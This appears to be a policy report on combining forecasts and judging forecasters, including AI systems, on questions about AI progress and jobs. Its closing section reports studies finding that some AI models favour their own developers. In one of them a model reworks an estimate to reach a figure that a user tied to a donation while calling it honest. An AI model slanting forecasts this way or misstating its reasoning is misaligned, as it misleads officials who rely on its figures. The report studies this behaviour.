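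A new panel on AI questions has no results from a previous season to use. Karvetski and colleagues offer a partial substitute, in which a language model scored people's written explanations for signs of good reasoning, such as the use of base rates. Choosing people by their average score over a season also improved the aggregate. Choosing individual forecasts by the quality of their explanations helped little, so a commissioner shouldn't give a forecast extra weight because its explanation is impressive. Human readers tended to prefer longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy.

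A forecaster's record on other subjects can be a poor guide to accuracy on AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, so giving extra weight to forecasters with good records in geopolitics would have made the combined forecasts of AI progress worse. Large weights are also risky in a small panel. If one person in the minister's panel counted 13 times as much as each of the others, the mean would be 11% if that person were the one at 5%, and 57% if it were the one at 70%. Equal weights are a sensible default until a few dozen of the AI questions the panel has answered have resolved.

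Giving later forecasts more weight is easier to justify in a fast-moving field, where news can come out after some people have answered, as METR's result did during LEAP's spring 2026 survey. An organiser can either invite everyone to update their forecasts on the last day or give the early ones less weight.

Forecasting platforms also choose how to combine forecasts, and some publish more than one aggregate. As *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* explains, Metaculus's Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, while its Metaculus Prediction weights forecasters by past performance and extremises the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. An official who quotes "the Metaculus forecast" should say which one.

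### When extremising is justified

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin of unknown bias to explain the case for extremising. Every bias is initially equally likely, so the chance of heads on the next flip is one-half. Two experts each see one earlier flip come up heads, and each correctly raises the probability to two-thirds. Averaging their forecasts gives two-thirds, which is right if both saw the same flip. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the right answer is three-quarters.

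The average is too cautious in the second case because it counts the original 50% twice, once in each expert's forecast. Extremising corrects this by raising the odds of 2 to the power 1.58, which gives odds of 3, or a probability of 75%. The same reasoning can apply to short-range AI questions. Suppose three specialists each give a 70% chance that a large data centre will open on time. One knows that the chips are on their way, another that the grid connection is ready, and the third that the building is on schedule. Each is unsure about the parts the others know, so someone who knew all three facts should be more confident than 70%. Extremising with a power of 1.5 would raise the forecast to 78%.

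Another reason to extremise a mean is that random error pulls it towards 50%. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note that if the best estimate is 99%, errors can take a forecast only one point higher but up to 99 points lower. Random error doesn't have this effect on the median, so a median needs less correction. Baron and colleagues also found cases where moving the aggregate towards 50% worked best, presumably because people had been overconfident.

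Choosing the power is the hard part. In the Good Judgment Project's first year, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, used powers of 3 to 4. By the fourth season, the project used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that the power is an extra number the analyst is free to choose. It cites a study by Satopää and colleagues of geopolitical forecasts, in which the best powers ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9. Applying that range to the geometric mean in the minister's example would give forecasts from 12% down to 0.1%. A department without data from its own panel has no good way to choose a power within that range.

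The usual correction, which pushes forecasts away from 50%, can move a forecast in the wrong direction. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue that analysts should push forecasts away from the base rate instead. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%. Suppose an occupation loses a fifth of its jobs in 5% of four-year periods. The minister's panel forecast of 15% is above that base rate, so the correction should raise it if the panel's members hold separate evidence. Applying the power of 1.5 to the odds relative to the base rate gives about 25%, whereas the usual formula gives 7%.

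Lichtendahl and colleagues add that the more information forecasters share, the weaker the case for extremising. This is a serious problem for long-range AI questions, on which most panellists have read the same papers and seen the same test results. They disagree mainly about how to interpret that evidence. One camp may see AI as another office technology that firms will take decades to absorb, while the other sees it as a substitute for the worker. Combining their forecasts brings in a second interpretation but little new evidence, so it gives no reason to make the combined forecast more confident.

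If only one camp's model is right and an official doesn't know which, the official should average the two camps' probabilities, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together a group of experts who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, who put it at 0.12%. An official who gives each camp an even chance of being right should use 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 1.7%, and extremising that with a power of 1.5 gives 0.2%, close to the sceptics' figure. The result is that low because both camps are below 50% and the sceptics are much further below it, not because any evidence has favoured the sceptics.

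For a divided panel, a reasonable compromise is to take the geometric mean within each camp, then the ordinary mean across camps. In the minister's panel, the three low answers combine to 5% and the two high ones to 56%. Weighting the camps by size gives 25%, and weighting them equally gives 30%. Choosing the weights still requires judgement, but the minister can see them and disagree. The organiser should describe the competing models in the questionnaire and ask panellists which they find more convincing, to avoid sorting them into camps by their answers afterwards.

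### What to put in a briefing

An aggregate of 25% could come from five people who all said 25%, or from a panel whose answers range from 2% to 70%. The minister can use the figure largely as given if the panel agreed, but if it was split, more research into which side is right might change the decision. A briefing should therefore give the spread as well as the aggregate, by listing every answer from a small panel or giving the range of the middle half of answers from a large one.

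The briefing should also give separate medians for experts and superforecasters. Suppose the minister's panel consists of three AI specialists, who said 5%, 40% and 70%, and two superforecasters, who said 2% and 10%. The medians are 40% and 6%. They show that the panellists' backgrounds matter, but they hide the specialist whose 5% is close to the superforecasters' forecasts, so the briefing should also include the main reasons on each side.

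Averaging experts' predicted dates can be misleading. If one expert is sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032 and another is sure of 2058 to 2062, averaging their dates gives about 2045, which both consider impossible. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2032 and no further increase until 2058, which is much more useful to a planner. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting at least two points on the combined distribution instead of a single year and, where there is room, the range of expert opinion. In its example, the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 25% to 100% that automation would arrive by 2103.

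The briefing should also name an observation that would help show which camp is right. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most. The minister's question about the number of administrative jobs at the end of 2027 could serve this purpose. Suppose the high camp gives a 60% chance that the number will have fallen by 5% by then, and the low camp gives 10%. The weight on the high camp would rise from 40% to 80% if the number fell that much, and drop to 23% if it didn't. Even if neither camp changed its forecast for 2030, the combined forecast would rise from 25% to about 45% in the first case and fall to about 16% in the second. The retraining scheme is worth funding if the combined forecast is above 20%, so the 2027 figures could reverse the decision.

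The briefing itself can be short:

The panel's average forecast is a 25% chance that administrative and secretarial jobs will fall by at least 20% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. The five answers range from 2% to 70%, with a median of 40% among the three AI specialists and 6% among the two superforecasters. Panellists with high forecasts expect AI to do most clerical work cheaply by 2028, and employers to stop replacing staff who leave. Those with low forecasts expect organisations to take many years to change how they work, as they did with earlier office software. The higher forecasts will become more credible if official figures show a fall of 5% or more by the end of 2027. If the figures don't show this, the department should reconsider the retraining scheme.

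## Checking the record on AI

Nobody can score the employment minister's panel on its 25% forecast until 2031. Until then, the department can look at how other AI forecasts have turned out. Most resolved questions are about benchmark scores, and forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on them. Far fewer are about jobs, revenue or harm, which matter more to most ministers.

### Tests before 2024

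In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money and horizons from six months to over six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, used a log score to grade forecasts on the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. This score gives zero to a forecast spread evenly over the range of possible answers and more to one concentrated near the true answer. Metaculus's aggregate averaged 0.70 on the AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all numerical questions on the site. About 30% of the aggregate's AI forecasts did no better than an even spread.

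The forecasts showed no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, but this error was small enough to be due to chance. Prieto doubts that some of these measures are very informative about AI. For instance, the computing questions included the total power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

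Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated, and superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

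Not every early test found the same bias. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers after ChatGPT came out and judged them "just right" overall. Metaculus analysed all the AI forecasts on its site and found they clearly beat naive baselines, although Prieto notes they were worse than the site's forecasts on other subjects.

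### What XPT's forecasters expected

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison of experts and superforecasters. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of those 38 were about AI results that came sooner than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

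| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

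The experts did better, but on average they still gave these results only about a one in four chance. All four results depended on how fast language models would improve, so it would be fairer to count the errors as one large mistake than four separate ones.

Neither group did better over the 38 questions as a whole. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, well within chance. Superforecasters seem to have made up for their weaker AI forecasts with better ones on other subjects. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected less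 change than the experts in both fields, which helped them on climate technology and hurt them on AI.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. A department should therefore ask any supplier to score its forecasts against a trend line, which takes little effort to draw.

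### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's review of 2025 covers a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The 421 respondents forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year. About a third also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
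| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
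| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These benchmark forecasts were much better than XPT's. Three were too low, the one for SWE-bench was too high, and the one for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Some of that accuracy was luck, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

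Most respondents came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030. They were therefore more optimistic about AI's abilities than the experts most governments consult. Even so, they badly underestimated revenue. The starting figure they saw was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Revenue grew about 4.8 times during the year, while many respondents assumed in their written explanations it would double or triple.

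Forecasts about AI risk were mediocre. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill, and they concern a company's assessment of its models rather than actual harm.

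### LEAP so far

The Forecasting Research Institute has apparently not yet published scores for its LEAP panel. Todd, a panel member, has compared some of the panel's forecasts with events up to autumn 2026. Todd chose which forecasts to compare. For two of the benchmarks, the comparison gives exact figures only for Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most other panellists'.

| Question | Forecast in 2025 or 2026 | What happened |
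|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard coding test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most panellists) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
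| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts depended heavily on who made them. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had earlier given a median of 40% for the end of 2025. An official who had consulted only LEAP would have expected much slower progress than those respondents did.

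But the table probably makes LEAP look too pessimistic. A forecast is known to be too low as soon as the measure passes it, but a forecast for December can't be shown to be too high until December. Todd forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion of revenue at the end of 2026 and now thinks that may be too high. A fair test would score all the questions with the same deadline once it had passed. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions had the same end date.

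The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive has nevertheless admitted to being "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities. The chief executive adds that both groups often underestimate progress, with exceptions such as studies of how much AI helps people do a task. In Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, forecasters expected AI to help novices far more than it did.

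There is less evidence about forecasts for the wider economy. Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and they were right. This is weak evidence of skill, because anyone who assumed no change would also have been right. No one has yet tested whether forecasters can predict when such an effect will occur.

### Older forecasts beside 2026

The largest known error concerns mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 LEAP's experts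 gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040, or about four percentage points a year if spread evenly. Todd's forecast was a 7% chance by December 2027.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that AI would take over AI research within a few years, and many readers thought it extreme. Todd estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

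Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made earlier predictions in a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical ones mostly held up. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves while they think, followed by agents, and was about right on the computing power used for the largest training run of 2024. The political and cultural predictions mostly failed. AI propaganda grew less than Kokotajlo had feared, and the internet didn't split into separate versions for different ideologies. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, which wrongly predicted that China would have centralised its AI companies by mid-2026.

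People still read Kokotajlo's 2021 essay because so much of it came true, while thousands of other predictions from that year have been forgotten. This one forecaster's success is therefore weak evidence of how well a typical forecaster would have done. The contrast between the essay's technical and political predictions is more informative because the same person made both at the same time.

### How far a short-term record goes

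Officials often have to rely on forecasts for the 2030s from people whose scored questions closed within a year or two. The evidence on longer horizons is limited. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. XPT extends the evidence to about three years, and its next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the same superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, a forecast that nobody will be able to score for decades.

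A good forecasting record may carry over less well to a new subject than to a longer horizon. A good record on benchmarks is evidence of skill at predicting what AI can do, but unemployment in 2035 also depends on other things. In the AI Digest survey, an average of 81% of the ranges for benchmarks contained the result, about what good calibration would produce, but the same group's ranges did worse on revenue and public concern.

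A buyer should also ask for a separate calibration chart of a supplier's AI questions, because a supplier with an excellent overall chart can still be biased on AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently biased.

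Short-term accuracy is also little help in deciding whose view of the long run to believe. In XPT, the correlations between accuracy on resolved questions and beliefs about risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to outperform all workers by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

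A department can reasonably use a good record on one-year forecasts to decide whose forecasts of next year's capabilities to trust, and can give that record some weight for capabilities two or three years away. It should treat the same people's forecasts of employment in the 2030s as informed opinion.

Officials can reasonably plan for AI capabilities to arrive earlier than a typical panel's median forecast. Moving every predicted date forward by a fixed amount to correct for past errors would be risky, because forecasters learn. Steinhardt's machine-learning researchers improved within a year, and LEAP's members have already raised their forecasts. Forecasts of social effects show no consistent error to correct.

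### How many questions it takes

Suppose two people forecast a series of independent events, each with a true chance of 70%. One always says 70% and the other always says 60%. When an event happens, the first person's Brier score is better by 0.07. When it doesn't, the first person's score is worse by 0.13. On average, the first person's score is better by only 0.01 per question, while the standard deviation of the difference on a single question is about 0.09.

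If d is the average lead and s is that standard deviation, the lead reaches two standard errors after about (2s / d)² questions, which here is about 340. With 340 questions, the better forecaster would pass this test only about half the time, and an 80% chance of passing would take about 680. Larger differences take far fewer questions to detect: if the second person always said 40%, the lead would reach two standard errors after about 37.

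XPT's 38 resolved questions could therefore have revealed only a large difference between experts and superforecasters, so its finding of parity doesn't show that the two groups are equally good. In a Metaculus contest, ten of the platform's professional forecasters outscored a team of AI systems by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally skilled teams would differ by at least 0.26 points per question about 94% of the time.

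FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says it takes over 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting, which can answer questions in bulk, so it benefits if people accept a high figure. But the calculation above suggests that the figure is realistic for small differences between forecasters. LEAP asks five or six questions per survey, or about 66 a year if it keeps to its monthly schedule. At that rate, it would need about 15 years to ask 1,000, and many of its questions don't close until 2030 or later.

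AI questions are also rarely independent, since one new model can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks in the same week. If the differences in forecast scores on 20 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as three independent questions. Adding more benchmark questions would help very little. A commissioner would learn more from questions on different subjects, such as chip exports, business adoption and court cases, with deadlines spread over several years.

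### The search for top AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute is using LEAP to identify "top AI forecasters". When it published the fourth survey, it said it then planned to look at what else the most accurate people believe. If it succeeds, governments would know which forecasters to ask, which would be more useful than another median from a panel that keeps underestimating progress. The Good Judgment Project did something similar after its first year, and its superforecasters stayed ahead for the next two years.

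A ranking always produces winners, even if everyone is equally skilled. LEAP's first three surveys involved about 400 experts and superforecasters. If their scores differed only by luck, the top 20 would still average about two standard deviations above the mean, but they would probably score near the mean in the next round.

A top group can expect to keep roughly its current lead multiplied by the correlation between people's scores from one period to the next. In the tournament data that Karvetski and colleagues analysed, that correlation was 0.70, so a group two standard deviations ahead would keep a lead of about 1.4 standard deviations. With few AI questions, the correlation could be much lower. At 0.2, the lead would shrink to 0.4 standard deviations, and the top group would be only slightly better than the rest of the panel.

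Luck can also look like consistent skill. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster AI progress of the previous year would continue. Panellists who assumed it would continue have since done well on one benchmark after another, but many of those successes come from that single correct guess. If progress slows in 2027, the same people could all fall to the bottom of the ranking.

The institute could reduce this risk by including questions on which enthusiasm about AI leads to worse scores. The question about public concern over technology was one in 2025, and another trial like Active Site's could provide more. A forecaster who expected both the jump in maths scores and the disappointing laboratory results would have shown more judgement than one who always expects AI to do well.

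A government could also choose the top group using one set of questions and test it on another, with the group's size and the scoring rule fixed in advance. The second set should close later and cover different subjects. Until the group passes that test, the government should ask for both its forecasts and the whole panel's. If the top group gives a 40% chance of large clerical job losses and the full panel gives 20%, the government should read the written reasons before giving either figure more weight.

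## Using AI systems as forecasters

Telling two good forecasters apart can take hundreds of scored questions, and few human panels answer that many. AI systems can answer that many at little extra cost, so they are easier to test than people, as well as cheaper to consult. By the second half of 2026, the best of them were about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that close within months. But a government that asks them about AI would be relying on products of the companies it wants to check.

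### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters consist of a general language model plus software that makes it research a question before answering. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater, which works in four steps:

1. Several copies of the model research the question separately. Each writes its own searches, uses the results to decide what to look up next, and gives a probability.
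2. A supervisor model reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them, for example by checking a base rate.
3. The supervisor produces a combined forecast.
4. A formula called Platt scaling moves the forecast away from 50%.

Repeated runs help because any single run may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate. A plain average of the runs is hard to beat. When Bridgewater's researchers had a supervisor model simply read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average. Having the supervisor look up disputed facts worked better. Searching for news improved the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114.

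The last step, Platt scaling, corrects for hedging, since language models may answer 60% when the evidence justifies 85%. It is mathematically equivalent to a form of extremising, which moves forecasts away from 50%. Unlike the organiser of a small human panel, an AI developer can use hundreds of past questions to estimate how large the correction should be.

Tests on past questions can overstate a system's accuracy because a search may return an article written after the event. Bridgewater's team estimated that about 1.65% of its search results contained later information. Buyers can avoid this problem by asking for results on questions that were still open when the system answered them.

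### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main public comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. It uses two types of question. Software writes the "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The "market" questions come from Metaculus, Polymarket and similar sites. Developers can enter systems that use search tools, extra training or several models at once.

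In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Columnist Tim Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) gives the scores a few months later. The scale runs from 50, for someone who answers 50% every time, to 100, for someone always certain and always right. Readers can work out the equivalent Brier scores from Harford's explanation of the scale.

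| Forecaster | ForecastBench score | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 | About 0.15 |

"Parity" here means that a statistical test could not rule out equal accuracy, which does not prove that accuracy was equal. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries.

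The comparison also relies on superforecasters' forecasts from 2024, whereas the AI systems have answered newer questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026.

On market questions, some systems may owe their accuracy to the prices ForecastBench gives them. *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted on a forecasting forum, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price, and that none demonstrably beat it. In Bridgewater's own tests on 76 market questions, its system had a Brier score of 0.085 without seeing prices, against 0.096 for the prices alone (lower is better). On a harder set of heavily traded questions about politics, economics and technology, the market did better, with a score of 0.111 against the system's 0.126.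 A department asking about an unpublished bill will have no market price to give the system, so it should look for scores earned without one.

### Good Judgment's objection

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the institute's announcement "clickbait". It mainly objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's teams normally debate a question and revise their answers. It also argues that some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really about data.

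The company had made a similar complaint in February. In LEAP's fifth survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, two years before the median expert's date. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the post left out a passage from the full report, in which many forecasters doubted that beating the benchmark would show better judgement in general.

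Good Judgment sells human forecasts to governments and companies, so it loses business if customers believe AI is as good. Its criticism of the summaries is still fair, because an official who reads "parity" is unlikely to guess that the human forecasts are two years old. Its other evidence is weaker. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which AI only matched the market on US interest rate decisions, and adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. But the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year. Good Judgment also says Metaculus's professionals beat AI "by a large margin" in every contest, which was no longer true by spring 2026.

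### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus has people and AI systems (bots) forecast the same questions at the same time, so the human forecasts aren't older than the AI ones. In the spring 2026 contest, ten of its professional forecasters answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them, and chose the ten bots for the bot team based on their results on other questions. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March.

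The scores below come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and from Wilson. Zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
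| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no clear progress for a year, then closed nearly all of the gap. The best individual forecasters are still human. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately in summer 2026, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI has won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins.

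ForecastBench and Metaculus produced nearly the same results with different questions and different human forecasters. A government can therefore treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to a good human panel on short-range questions with plenty of public information.

### What changes for a government

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system can answer the employment minister's six questions every morning, so a department could find out the same day whether a new model or a court ruling had changed the forecast.

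The larger change is that a department can ask many more questions. Suppose the effect of a licensing law depends on ten conditions, each of which may or may not hold. That gives 1,024 combinations. A panellist who spent five minutes on each would need about 85 hours, while an AI system would only need more computing time. Officials could use the results to find the few conditions that matter, then ask a human panel about those.

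AI could also forecast from classified papers, which most superforecasters aren't cleared to read. Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* promotes the company's own forecasting model, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so an agency could keep it on its own machines. Bridgewater found live web search important for accuracy, but an isolated machine can't do it. The agency would have to copy news onto the closed network every day, because sending searches out could reveal what it was investigating.

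Departments can use people and AI together. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people forecast more accurately with an AI assistant, even one that the researchers had told to be overconfident. Harford notes that forecasting exercises are useful partly because experts and decision-makers have to think a problem through together. An official who only reads the final number misses that benefit.

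### Long horizons, rare events and conditional questions

Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus has yet shown how well AI forecasts the 2030s, but one study gives reason for concern. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models on the strategy game Freeciv, in which a player's treasury or territory can grow quickly and then collapse. Each model gave a range of outcomes for several points in the future. More capable models gave better forecasts at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42).

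The same pattern appeared in data on measles, Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation. More capable models extended rapid growth further, so their upper estimates were far too high when the growth stopped. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, but its central forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented improved their forecasts for Covid-19 but not for hyperinflation.

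AI companies' revenue and computing power have also grown very fast, and that fast growth could end. A good forecasting record from the growth years can't rule out this weakness. Yes-or-no questions may also fail to reveal it. In the Freeciv test, the more capable models had better Brier scores but worse ranges. An agency should therefore ask for ranges and score the whole range.

A correction for hedging that works on everyday questions may be dangerous when applied to rare catastrophes. For example, extremising with a power of 1.5 turns a 3% forecast into 0.5%, and it would take a very long time to find out which figure was better. Until someone has tested the correction on rare events, an agency should ask to see both the original and the corrected forecast.

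Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, so a department could easily buy a thousand of them without knowing how accurate they are. Questions about a policy's causal effect are harder still, but in the strategy game Freeciv, researchers can test forecasts directly by reloading a saved game, changing one decision and seeing what happens.

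AI systems have also tended to underestimate AI, as people do. According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one within months. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports several models' predictions of AI benchmark scores for 2026 and 2027. All the models predicted further gains, but of substantially different sizes.

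### Asking a company's model about AI

An AI model's forecasts may favour the company that made it. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having users ask how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst while mentioning a possible investment. Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The biases were often small, and the tests don't rank the models fairly because the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude.

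Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models to discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own developers' controversies more favourably than those of other companies. The study found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. Finke and Casper can't tell whether the developers intended this. They studied commentary rather than probability estimates, but the same favouritism could appear in the written reasons that officials read with a model's forecast.

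An AI forecaster's stated reasons may not reveal its bias. In one of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user asked for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and added that an answer of 40 million or less would send money to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly calling the estimate honest.

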